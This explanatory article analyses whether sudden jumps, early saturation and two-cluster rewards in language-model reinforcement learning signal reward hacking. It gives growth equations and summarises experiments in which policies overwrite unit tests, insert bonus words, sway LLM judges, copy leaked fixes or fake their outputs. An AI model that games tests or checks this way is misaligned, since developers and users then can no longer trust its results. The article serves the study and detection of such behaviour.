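# Sudden jumps, early saturation and two-cluster rewards in language-model reinforcement learning: how well they signal reward hacking

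## What do reward curves and reward histograms show during training?

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers apply the method to large language models that have already learned to write by predicting text. They started with mathematics and coding, where a program can check the work, according to interviews with builders of training tasks that Barber and Denain reported for the research group Epoch AI.

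Reinforcement learning in which a program does the scoring is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program, or verifier, runs unit tests (small automated checks) on code and compares the final answer to a math problem with a stored answer. It usually gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

Training runs can take a long time. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source training tool, gives a time of about a day on eight graphics processors for its beginner's example, which uses a very small model. Engineers follow a run through plots of the reward. Many engineers take a sudden jump, an early arrival at the maximum reward, or a split into two clusters as a sign of reward hacking, meaning that the model has found a way to collect reward without doing the task.

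### One training step, worked through

The policy is the language model being trained. For any prompt, it assigns some probability to every possible response. The base model is that model before the run. One step of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common RLVR algorithm that the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper introduced, works as follows.

The training program draws a batch of prompts, say 32 programming problems. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of, say, 16 responses, called rollouts, with enough randomness that they differ. The verifier gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If 4 of the 16 rollouts for a problem pass, the group's mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25, which is also the prompt's pass rate.

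GRPO gives each rollout an advantage, which in its simplest form is the rollout's reward minus the group mean. The four passing rollouts each get 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and the twelve failures each get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so the advantages sum to 3 − 3 = 0. The sum is zero in every group, whatever the pass rate, which is why a textbook chapter from Manning treats the mean advantage as little more than a sanity check.

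The update then changes the model's weights so that the passing rollouts become more probable on this prompt and the failing ones less. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout carries the same advantage (*When Self-Belief Misleads*, 2026), so a pass reinforces everything in the rollout, useful or not. Clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probability limits the size of the change. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference copy, can limit it too, but Hugging Face's tool leaves this penalty off by default.

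Many implementations also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With 0/1 rewards and a pass rate p, that deviation is √(p(1 − p)), here 0.43, and the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. The division matters most when successes are rare. If only 1 rollout of 16 passes, the division raises its advantage from +0.94 to +3.87. Hugging Face lets users switch the division off or compute the deviation over the whole batch. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) divides by the deviation only where it exceeds 1. The deviation of 0/1 rewards is at most 0.5, so under that rule their advantage is always the reward minus the group mean.

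GRPO responds only to reward differences within a group. If all 16 rollouts pass, or all 16 fail, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that step's policy update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that this holds however many of the rollouts were wrong.

### Proxy reward and true reward

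A verifier scores only what it can check, which may fall short of what the engineers want. For example, when a problem asks for a function and the verifier is a handful of unit tests, the policy can get a reward of 1 by writing the function or by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs from a list. If it has permission to edit the project's files, it can also get a reward of 1 by rewriting the tests so that they always pass.

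The proxy reward is the reward that training uses. The true reward measures whether the policy did the intended task, and engineers keep it out of training. Reward hacking is earning proxy reward without doing the intended task, and an exploit is a specific behaviour that does this, such as rewriting the tests.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds a small environment where both the proxy reward and the true reward can be computed exactly. The policy must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it works on two files, one holding the problem and one holding the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns True. The true reward is 1 if the expression equals the target and uses each number exactly once. A rollout with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0 is a hack. Two of the trained models ended up using different exploits. One overrode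 the check in the test file, and the other changed the target to a number it could reach.

In that environment, one can plot the two rewards together and watch them separate. Some other research runs also allow this comparison. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training on a leaky evaluator while a strict evaluator checks the same submissions, and reports a pass rate for each. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* logs the gap between an exploitable verifier and a secure one as a separate metric.

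Ordinary runs have no second curve showing true quality, because an engineer who had a strict, cheap verifier would normally train on it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning* states that when a language model grades against a written rubric, the true quality of an output is usually unobservable, so a rising score may mean improvement or exploitation. People therefore try to detect hacking from the shape of the proxy reward alone.

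Hacking is also easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training prompts but fails to carry the skill to new ones. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation, in which optimising the proxy objective improves the true objective for a while and then makes it worse. Testing on new prompts reveals overfitting, but not an exploit that also works on those prompts.

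### Four quantities that share a dashboard

The "reward curve" usually means the mean training reward, averaged over all rollouts in the current step. It is noisy because each step draws different prompts. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a training service that the company is now winding down, warns that this makes values from different steps not directly comparable. The curve may also add several rewards together. Khalifa and colleagues trained on the test result plus a small reward for correct formatting. With a combined reward like this, the maximum may not be 1, and a rise can come entirely from the policy learning the format. Hugging Face's tool also logs each component separately, and those curves are worth checking first.

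Reward on held-out prompts is the average over a fixed set that never enters training. This curve is steadier than the training curve because the prompts don't change. The two rewards can also differ in level. In OpenAI's sample log, the same checkpoint scores 0.42 on the training batch and 0.68 on the validation set. Both sets usually share the same grader, so OpenAI warns that a model with a good validation score may have learned to hack the grader, and advises users to inspect its outputs before deploying it.

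A reward histogram shows how many rollouts got each reward. With a 0/1 verifier, it has only two bars, and the mean reward determines their heights. If the mean is 0.25, a quarter of the rollouts got 1 and the rest got 0. The histogram therefore adds no information to the reward curve, which already shows the mean. It adds information only when rewards can take intermediate values, as they can with a reward model (a neural network trained on preference data to score responses) or an LLM judge that grades on a scale.

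The histogram of per-prompt pass rates groups prompts by the share of their rollouts that passed. With 16 rollouts per prompt, there are 17 possible values, from 0/16 to 16/16. The histogram can differ completely between two runs whose reward curves are identical. For example, in a batch of 32 prompts with 16 rollouts each, 128 of the 512 rollouts pass if every prompt has 4 passes, but also if 8 prompts have 16 passes and the other 24 have none.

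| Quantity | Run A | Run B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean training reward | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Per-sample rewards | 75% at 0, 25% at 1 | 75% at 0, 25% at 1 |
| Per-prompt pass rates | one peak, at 0.25 | two peaks, at 0 and at 1 |
| Standard deviation over the whole batch | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Standard deviation within groups, averaged | 0.43 | 0 |
| Groups with no spread | 0% | 100% |

Run A has a learning signal on every prompt, but Run B has none, so training on its batch would change nothing. The first two rows, which most people plot, don't distinguish the runs.

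Hugging Face's list of metrics for its trainer doesn't include a histogram of pass rates. The closest metric is the share of prompts whose sampled answers all get the same reward, which mixes problems that the policy always solves with problems that it never solves. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, which documents a similar way of training image generators, therefore gives two possible explanations when this share stays above one half: saturation or badly calibrated difficulty.

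The current Hugging Face manual defines the metric reward_std as the spread over the full batch. An older edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines it as the average spread within groups, and swift, another training library, still computes it that way. For run B, the first definition gives 0.43 and the second gives 0. Anyone comparing two dashboards, or one dashboard before and after a software upgrade, should check which definition is in use.

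### Three anomalies

A jump is a rise in mean reward that follows slow or no growth, takes up a small part of the run, and is large compared with the curve's earlier step-to-step variation. A report of a jump means little unless it states whether the curve shows training or held-out reward, how much the reward rose, and over how many steps.

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions, with GPT-4o as the LLM judge supplying the reward. In one run, the share of answers judged correct on a held-out question set stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. Over the same window, the share on the training questions rose from roughly 30% to 95%. The other 15 runs looked normal. Su immediately suspected an exploit, because he expected genuine learning to look gradual and found so large a gain on questions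 outside the training data implausible.

The suspicion was correct. On a fixed sample of 150 held-out questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of the model's answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% for the base model. The model had picked up a style of headings and bullet points that swayed the judge. Su's post does not explain why the curve stands near 95% when the judge accepted only 31.3% of the final sample. The same kind of judge scored the held-out questions, so the held-out curve jumped along with the training curve and did not expose the hack. This is also a single, selected case, since people write up jumps that turn out to be hacks but seldom write up harmless ones.

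In early saturation, mean reward comes close to its maximum and stays there while most of the planned training is still to come. A plateau means only that reward has stopped rising, at whatever level. Early plateaus are common. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta describe a consistent one in GRPO runs on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Early saturation worries people because problems chosen to be hard should not become trivial in a few hundred steps, and a verifier that accepts almost anything would produce the same curve. WalkingLabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide* gives "reward too loose" as the likely problem when nearly all rewards are 1. Saturation also limits learning when there is no reward hacking, since groups in which every rollout passes have no advantage left to learn from. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) studies learning beyond that point.

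A reward histogram is bimodal, or split into two clusters, when it has two separate peaks with a trough between them. What the split means depends on which rewards are plotted. Per-sample rewards from a 0/1 verifier can take only two values, so two peaks there are uninformative. Two peaks among graded scores could mean that some rollouts use an exploit and others do not. rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy* describes an open-source monitor that looks for this pattern, on the theory that one cluster holds "normal" rewards and the other "hacked" ones. Two peaks among per-prompt pass rates, as in run B, could mean that an exploit works on some problems and fails on the rest, but run B would look the same if a quarter of its problems were easy and the others too hard for the model.

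Cases like Su's show that reward hacking can produce sudden jumps, early saturation and two-cluster rewards. They don't show how often it does, and some exploits may spread too slowly to produce these shapes. They also don't show how often the shapes appear in runs without hacking. If that happens nearly as often as in runs with hacking, the shapes are weak evidence of hacking.

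## Why does reward often jump when a model finds an exploit?

Su's held-out curve was almost flat for hundreds of steps before it jumped. This pattern can occur without any change to the grader or the training settings. Reinforcement makes a rewarded behaviour more common, so it appears in more rollouts and is reinforced more often. The behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first and speeds up as it becomes less rare.

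### The growth equation

Suppose the policy uses an exploit on some prompt with probability p, the exploit always earns a reward of 1, and every other attempt earns 0. In a large group of rollouts, the mean reward is p, so the exploit's advantage is 1 − p.

Suppose also that each training step changes the logarithm of a behaviour's probability in proportion to its advantage, with a constant k for the speed of learning. The exploit's relative growth per step is then k(1 − p), which gives

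dp/dt = k p (1 − p),

where t counts training steps. This is the logistic equation, which also describes an epidemic in a population of fixed size. The factor p keeps growth small at the start, and the factor 1 − p flattens it at the end. Growth is fastest at p = 0.5, where the exploit gains k/4 per step.

Under this law the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by exactly k at every step. An exploit that starts at a share p₀ therefore reaches 50% after

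t = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / k steps.

With k = 0.23, the value that fits one of the experiments below, an exploit that starts in 0.1% of rollouts needs about 20 steps to reach 10%, about 19 more to reach 90%, and another 10 to reach 99%.

The early part of this growth is hard to see in mean reward. If honest attempts pass with probability s, an exploit used in a fraction p of rollouts raises the mean from s to s + p(1 − s). In a batch of 512 rollouts with s = 0.25, an exploit in 1% of rollouts adds 0.75 percentage points, while chance typically moves the mean by about 1.9 points. At 10% the exploit adds 7.5 points, and over the next 19 steps its contribution grows by another 60. The plot therefore looks flat and then jumps, although the log-odds of using the exploit rise at the same pace throughout.

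1 − s is also the reward gap between the exploit and an honest attempt, and in this simple model k is proportional to it. An exploit should therefore spread fastest on problems the policy can't yet solve, and it earns no extra reward on problems the policy always solves. The equation doesn't distinguish exploits from correct techniques, so a correct technique that starts out rare would follow the same curve.

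The assumption of a constant push is generous to rare behaviours. The policy has to produce an exploit before an update can reinforce it, and plain gradient ascent on a softmax policy (the standard kind, which turns a score for each option into a probability) reflects this. The push on the log-odds then scales with p(1 − p) as well, so that, for another constant c,

dp/dt = c [p(1 − p)]².

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) models training as gradient ascent in continuous time. Its equations reduce to the same squared growth law if the difference between the average gradient directions of accepted and rejected responses is held fixed. For a rare behaviour with starting share p₀, the time to reach 50% is then roughly 1/(c p₀), so halving p₀ about doubles it. Under the logistic law, halving p₀ adds only ln 2/k, or three steps at k = 0.23. Dividing advantages by the group's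 standard deviation lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.5 when the exploit is the only source of reward differences.

### Planted keywords

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted reinforcement learning, describes small experiments that can test these laws. Each run trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, for 100 steps with batches of 128. The training program added a bonus to the reward whenever a response contained a chosen word, and the prompt never mentioned the bonus. The researchers could count every hack exactly by checking each response for the word.

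In one set of runs, the prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest, and each run had a different bonus word. The researchers recorded how often the untrained model used the word and how many steps passed before half of the responses contained it. The table compares their measurements with the two laws, with k and c each chosen to match the measurement for "midnight".

| Bonus word | Share before training | Hits, if out of 640 | Measured steps to 50% | Logistic law | Squared law | Batches of 128 with no hit at the start |
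| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 535 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 11 | 11 | 4 | under 0.1% |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 18 | 18 (fitted) | 18 (fitted) | 13% |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 44 | 23 | 56 | 55% |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2 | 45 | 25 | 83 | 67% |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | over 100 | 28 | 165 | 82% |

The logistic law does well on the common words. It gives 11 steps for "forgotten", as the researchers measured, and it agrees with the low end of their estimate that each doubling of the starting share saves three to five steps. This is a weak test, though, because it uses only one fitted word and one predicted word.

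When a word's starting share is below 1%, the logistic law predicts far too few steps. It gives 25 for "copper" against a measured 45, and 28 for "Tuesday", which had reached only 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. This may be because the law assumes that every step reinforces the word equally, but a batch without the word can't reinforce it. At its starting share, "Tuesday" would be missing from about four batches in five (last column). The squared law drops the assumption of equal reinforcement but predicts too many steps, 83 for "copper" and 165 for "Tuesday". Real training seems to fall between the two, perhaps because optimisers such as AdamW rescale small gradients upwards.

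The low shares are also rough estimates. All six percentages match whole numbers of hits in 640 samples (five batches of 128), which would mean one hit for "Tuesday", two for "copper" and three for "ocean". Those counts are too small to rank the words reliably, but sampling error doesn't explain the mismatch with the logistic law. For "copper" to take 45 steps under that law, its true starting share would have to be about 0.003%, and the chance of seeing it at least twice in 640 samples would then be about 1 in 5,000.

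Between "midnight" and "ocean", the wait rises by about 15 steps for each halving of the share, five times the rate among the common words. Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flattening below 1%, but that holds only between "ocean" and "copper", which differ by a single hit.

The words also differ in how easily they fit the stories, not only in frequency. "Copper" fits a forest story easily, as in a copper key, and rewarding it changed little else in the stories. Rewarding "Tuesday" shifted nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, including "iron", which rose by 20 points. The policy had to move to a different kind of story, so k may well be lower for "Tuesday" than for "copper".

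Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe, and that rare hacks only take longer to learn. Its experiments support this for hacks as rare as one in several hundred samples, but don't test exploits that the untrained model would produce once in a million attempts. If the wait grows roughly as 1/p₀, learning such an exploit would take longer than any realistic run unless something else made it more likely first.

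### Three phases and a peak in variance

A further set of experiments used structured prompts. One asked for a short text on the benefits of exercise that met up to nine checks, such as "no commas" and "exactly five sentences". The hidden bonus went to the word "silver". Prime Intellect divides these runs into three phases:

- In the baseline phase, almost no responses contain the word, and the hidden reward hardly varies within a group.
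- In the fast ramp, the share climbs from near zero to about one half in roughly 20 steps.
- In the phase that Prime Intellect calls liftoff, the share crosses one half and stays above it, and the variation within groups disappears as nearly every response contains the word.

The length of the ramp agrees with the logistic law, which predicts 20 steps to go from 1% to 50% at k = 0.23, the value fitted to "midnight". The ramp came from a different word and different prompts, so part of the agreement may be luck.

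In every run that hacked, the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked no more than two steps from liftoff, when "silver" appeared in 34% to 58% of responses. Prime Intellect takes this as evidence that hacking takes off when the learning signal on the hidden reward is strongest, but the result is mostly arithmetic. The variance of a yes-or-no quantity with probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest at one half, and Prime Intellect defined liftoff as the point where p crosses one half. At 34%, the variance is already 90% of its maximum. The measurement does show that groups contained both hacking and non-hacking responses. If each prompt's responses had been all hacking or all non-hacking, as in run B, the variance within groups would have stayed near zero.

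The peak is therefore a possible warning sign, but only for someone who already knows which behaviour to count. An engineer who doesn't plot the hidden reward separately would see the combined reward rise by at most the bonus's weight.

### What the intended task contributes

The reward in these runs was a weighted sum of the hidden bonus and the visible reward (the score on the stated checks). Prime Intellect kept the prompt and the bonus fixed and changed how the checks counted towards the visible reward.

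| How the checks counted | Visible reward during training | Steps to 50% hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All checks must pass | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Hacking emerged earliest when the policy could make no progress on the checks, and almost as early when it had no room left to improve on them. Prime Intellect explains this as competition for a limited learning signal. Much of each update goes towards the checks when responses differ in visible reward, but when they all score the same, only the bonus distinguishes them. In implementations that divide by the standard deviation, variation in the visible reward also increases the divisor, which shrinks the bonus's share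 of the advantage.

The competition delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. Even with seven improvable checks, half of the responses contained "silver" by step 77. In another variant, the researchers banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains. The ban made a perfect score harder to reach, and hacking increased.

Whether these results carry over to ordinary RLVR depends on how the rewards combine. If they are summed, the bonus still raises the total when the visible reward is at its maximum. With a single 0/1 verifier, a rollout that solves the task already gets the full reward, so an exploit adds nothing. The unreachable case transfers well to coding and mathematics, since an exploit raises the reward on problems the policy can't solve. The saturated case transfers only where a run adds several rewards together, or where the exploit also takes less work than solving the problem and something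 in the setup rewards brevity.

An instruction not to write about metals also brought hacking forward, from step 64 to step 41 in the one-billion-parameter model and from step 66 to step 53 in the three-billion-parameter version. Prime Intellect suggests that naming metals makes metal words more likely even when the instruction is to avoid them, which would mean a higher p₀ in the growth equation.

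### A loophole in a coding environment

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces a coding environment whose flaw is less artificial than planted words and closer to a mistake an engineer might make. The policy, Qwen3-4B, works on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. The grader calls run_tests(), a function that holds the unit tests. If the response defines its own function with that name, the new definition replaces the real tests. The prompt mentions the function's name but doesn't say that the model can overwrite it.

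Before training, Qwen3-4B overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. The team used 256 rollouts per batch, so at that rate about four batches in five would contain no attempt. The policy discovered the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 of the 200 GRPO training steps. The team doesn't tie "discovered" to a particular share of rollouts, so this onset isn't directly comparable with Prime Intellect's 50% mark. By the end, about 79% of responses on held-out problems passed only because they overwrote the tests, and another 14% solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway. The same model trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time, so the loophole explains the rise.

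The 14% would be hard to find in a reward curve. A correct solution and a hack earn the same reward here, so the policy can drift from one to the other while the curve stays flat. This happened late in some runs, where correct answers with overwritten tests gave way to plain hacks. According to Moya and colleagues, the share of hacks grows when the sum of two terms is positive. The first term increases with the share of accepted responses that are hacks, because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to that share. The second can be positive or negative, depending on whether learning to solve problems also makes hacking more likely.

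Runs differed most from one another when the team tried to stop the hacking with imperfect detectors. Most ended either with no hacking or with hacking in 40% to 60% of responses. Self-reinforcing growth would produce this pattern, because a few undetected hacks early on can determine whether a run ends up hacking.

In one run, hacking spread even though a hack earned only 0.3 more on average than an honest failure. A simulated detector, right 90% of the time, removed the correctness reward from the hacks it caught. A caught hack earned 0.5, the small reward for correct formatting, and a missed one earned 3.5. The average hack therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, while an honest failure earned 0.5. The detector missed a few hacks at around step 50, and by about step 100 hacking made up some 20% of rollouts. The detector had shrunk the reward gap, but under the growth equation hacking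 grows as long as the gap is positive. The onset of hacking also varies with the training recipe, enough that *SimHack* (2026) fits a simulator to reference runs to predict it.

### Exploits that nobody planted

Developers of larger models have described exploits that nobody planted. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported that its model GLM-5.2 cheated more often than its predecessor during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, the model downloaded solutions from GitHub and searched the file system for hidden tests. In response, Zhipu AI added a filter that flags suspicious commands and an LLM judge that checks their intent. The system blocks the offending command and returns a dummy result so the rollout can continue.

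*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model family from Xiaomi, describes much the same exploit. Asked to repair a bug in an old version of a software package, the policy would install a newer version and copy the fix from it. The developers removed leaked solutions from the training environments, then used a separate "hack agent" to search for remaining weaknesses. It found many exploits that the developers had never seen during training, probably because the policy's starting probability for those exploits was too low for them to appear in its rollouts. The developers also set the reward of every confirmed hack to zero before computing advantages, which removes the reward gap for hacks that are caught. The LeetCode run with the 90% detector suggests that undetected hacks can still be enough for hacking to grow.

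Weak verifiers are common. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, generated 14,601 tasks for training command-line agents and had GPT-5.6 Sol review them. It judged that 76.4% had verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution and that another 10.9% leaked the answer. A model trained with the same recipe on the repaired tasks scored 65.6% on the Terminal-Bench Lite benchmark, compared with 59.8% for one trained on the original tasks. The researchers think the repairs probably helped by leaving fewer shortcuts, but they didn't measure how often the policy had used any.

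They did lightly check the trained model's attempts at a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and found two clear hacks. In one, the model read a cipher's secret key from the program's memory instead of breaking the cipher. In the other, it deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files and wrote the answers by hand. Both attempts scored 0.

These accounts show that exploits arise even when researchers don't plant them, but none includes a plot of hacking against training steps. Most of the evidence that hacking increases in a jump comes from experiments on small models, where researchers chose and planted an exploit that the policy could find within a short run.

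### An older meaning of "phase transition"

People who expect hacking to arrive suddenly often cite *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The study trained agents in four simulations, covering traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management and an Atari game, using nine proxy rewards that each differed slightly from the true reward. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents ended up with lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt, which the paper calls a phase transition.

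In one case, the proxy reward was the average speed of cars on a highway, and the true aim was a short commute. Small policy networks let a car merge from the on-ramp, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp permanently. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the stopped car never arrived.

In most of these results, Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, with a separate training run for each size. A threshold in size doesn't imply that reward jumps during any single run. Such a threshold fits better with Zhipu AI's observation that the newer GLM model cheated more than the older one. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues also varied the number of training steps. The proxy reward and the true reward rose together at first, and then further training on the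 proxy lowered the true reward.

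## Why do some exploits spread fast, others slowly and others not at all?

*SimHack* found that how often a model uses an exploit before training does not predict which exploits take over first. Prime Intellect's results with planted keywords suggest that the most common ones would, but *SimHack* tested this on a much larger set of runs. The team trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters 325 times on LeetCode problems, under 33 recipes. A recipe fixes the starting model, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. Onset here means the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack.

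Some policies that hacked more often before training took much longer to reach onset than policies that hacked less. This is consistent with the growth equation, in which the time to onset depends on the speed constant k as well as the starting share. With k = 0.1, an exploit that starts in 1% of rollouts takes 46 steps to reach half of them. With k = 0.23, an exploit that starts in 0.1% takes 30 steps.

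### What the recipe changes

Hacking began earlier with more rollouts per prompt. The team's explanation is that a rare hack has more chances to appear and earn reward. If a hack has a probability of 0.1% on some prompt, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing it, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. However, at 16 prompts per step, a run with 64 rollouts per prompt samples four times as many responses per step as a run with 16, so hacking that began at an earlier step may not have begun after fewer total rollouts.

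The order of the problems had a large effect on when hacking began. Starting with easy problems, which is common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders. This may be because the hard problems then come together late in the run, when few honest attempts earn reward alongside the hacks. The team also designed four orders to delay hacking. On the same problems, hacking took 96.6% more steps to begin, on average, with these orders than with four ordinary ones.

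A lower learning rate shrinks each update, so it should slow the whole process. In the main test it may have prevented onset altogether. If a run never reaches onset, the team records its last training step as the onset. For the one recipe with a reduced learning rate, the median onset of five real runs exactly matched that of five others, which probably means that most of the runs never reached onset.

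The onset of hacking also varied between runs of the same recipe. Across eight recipes, the median onset of five runs differed from the median of another five by 23.5% on average, and by 45% in the worst case. A run that shows no hacking for 100 steps is therefore limited evidence about the next run of the same recipe.

The team built a simulator to forecast onset before a run starts. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities, computes advantages much as GRPO does, and adjusts the probabilities on every prompt, including those outside the batch. The size of the adjustments comes from real runs in which every rollout was labelled.

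After fitting on ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator predicted the median onset for each of the eight recipes on the larger model with an average error of 11.3%. It also ranked the recipes well, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect ordering), against 0.67 for the five real runs. Without the recipe on which both methods had zero error, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs. The simulator needs labelled runs on the same pool of problems, so it can't be used to warn of an exploit that nobody has identified.

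Another result from these runs helps explain why starting frequency is a poor guide to which exploits spread. In some of them, the prompt showed a few example tests, and the grader also accepted code that passed only those. At the start, honest but faulty programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common, and programs that hard-coded the example answers were much rarer. Yet the hard-coded programs took over. Hard-coding works on every problem, whereas a faulty program for one problem is no use on the next.

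### Hacking that recedes and returns

A count of hacking attempts can mislead during a run as well as before it. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two models of three to four billion parameters, on LeetCode problems. They gave the policy permission to rewrite the function that runs the tests, but the prompt never suggested doing so. In all five runs of each model, hacking followed the same course:

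- From the very first step, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but most of them earned little. The policy wrote real assertions, and its own solution failed them.
- Between roughly steps 10 and 25, the policy went back to honest attempts. Few of these passed, because the problems were too hard for it.
- From about step 25, rewriting returned and took over. The new versions replaced the assertions with print statements, which can't fail.

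Judging by the number of rewritten tests, hacking appeared to be declining at step 20, but by the end of training Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%.

Wu and Tang suggest, without testing it, that the honest phase improved the policy's later hacks by teaching it what a passing output looks like. There may be a simpler explanation. A rewrite that fails earns no more than an honest failure, so nothing reinforces it, while a print statement always passes. If print-based rewrites were present but rare from the start, then under the growth equation they would spread unnoticed while the more common, useless rewrites died out. The total rate of rewriting would then fall and rise again without the policy discovering anything new. The difference between rewrites that pass and rewrites that fail may also have weakened the forecast in *SimHack*, whose labels count some failed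 attempts at overwriting the tests as hacks.

Wu and Tang have good evidence on what brings hacking back. They limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, testing limits from 50 down to 10, and hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions and never returned to hacking during the run, whereas Llama solved fewer of the problems and did return to it.

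### Inherited or amplified?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies wrong answers that a verifier accepts or whether the trained model merely inherits them from the base model.

Suppose the base model answers a prompt correctly 40% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 10% of the time, and gives a rejected answer the other 50% of the time. If training only removes the rejected answers, the policy ends up correct 80% of the time and hacking 20% of the time. The hack is inherited, because it makes up one in five accepted answers both before and after training. It is amplified if its share of accepted answers grows. A rise in its share of all rollouts doesn't by itself show amplification, since here that share doubles from 10% to 20% through inheritance alone.

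Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use inheritance as their baseline, meaning that accepted responses to a prompt keep the relative probabilities they had before training. They restate a known proof that this holds exactly at the optimum of training with a KL penalty, because the optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor. Real training takes a limited number of steps, often with little or no penalty, so it may not reach that optimum.

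Two of the studies usually cited as reassuring concern random errors. In one, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and flipped the test results of randomly chosen groups of rollouts. Flipping a whole group turns each advantage A into −A. At a noise rate q, the average advantage is (1 − q)A − qA = (1 − 2q)A, so 20% noise reduces it to 60% of its original size without changing its sign. Average reward on held-out problems stayed within one percentage point of clean training up to 20% noise and within about two points at 30%. The uncertainty intervals are wide, and at 20% noise a loss of 2.9 points remains possible.

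*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a general condition for training to succeed when the verifier makes random errors. It depends on J, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is positive, wrong answers die out and the errors only slow the process. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has J = 0.5, so training should still succeed.

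We can't infer much about exploits from either result. Plesner and colleagues redraw the noise each time a prompt comes up, so no particular wrong answer is reliably rewarded, and they say that their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots. A verifier with a persistent blind spot accepts a specific wrong answer every time, just as it accepts the right one, so the difference in acceptance between the two is zero even though the average J may be well above zero. J also falls as the policy moves towards the wrong answers that get rewarded.

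In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add decimal numbers, using verifiers with deliberate, consistent flaws. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and true accuracy stalled below the level reached in clean training. Another verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy added it and mostly kept its sound reasoning, but its accuracy again stalled. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code-like text followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

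The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer instead of both, the initial error rate fell but the final result was worse. Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. Their results suggest that the outcome depends on how common the phrase is at the start and whether responses containing it tend to be correct. Common phrases that went with bad answers led to collapse. Rare phrases spread if they went with good answers and faded if they went with bad ones. So training can make an exploit less common even if nobody fixes the verifier.

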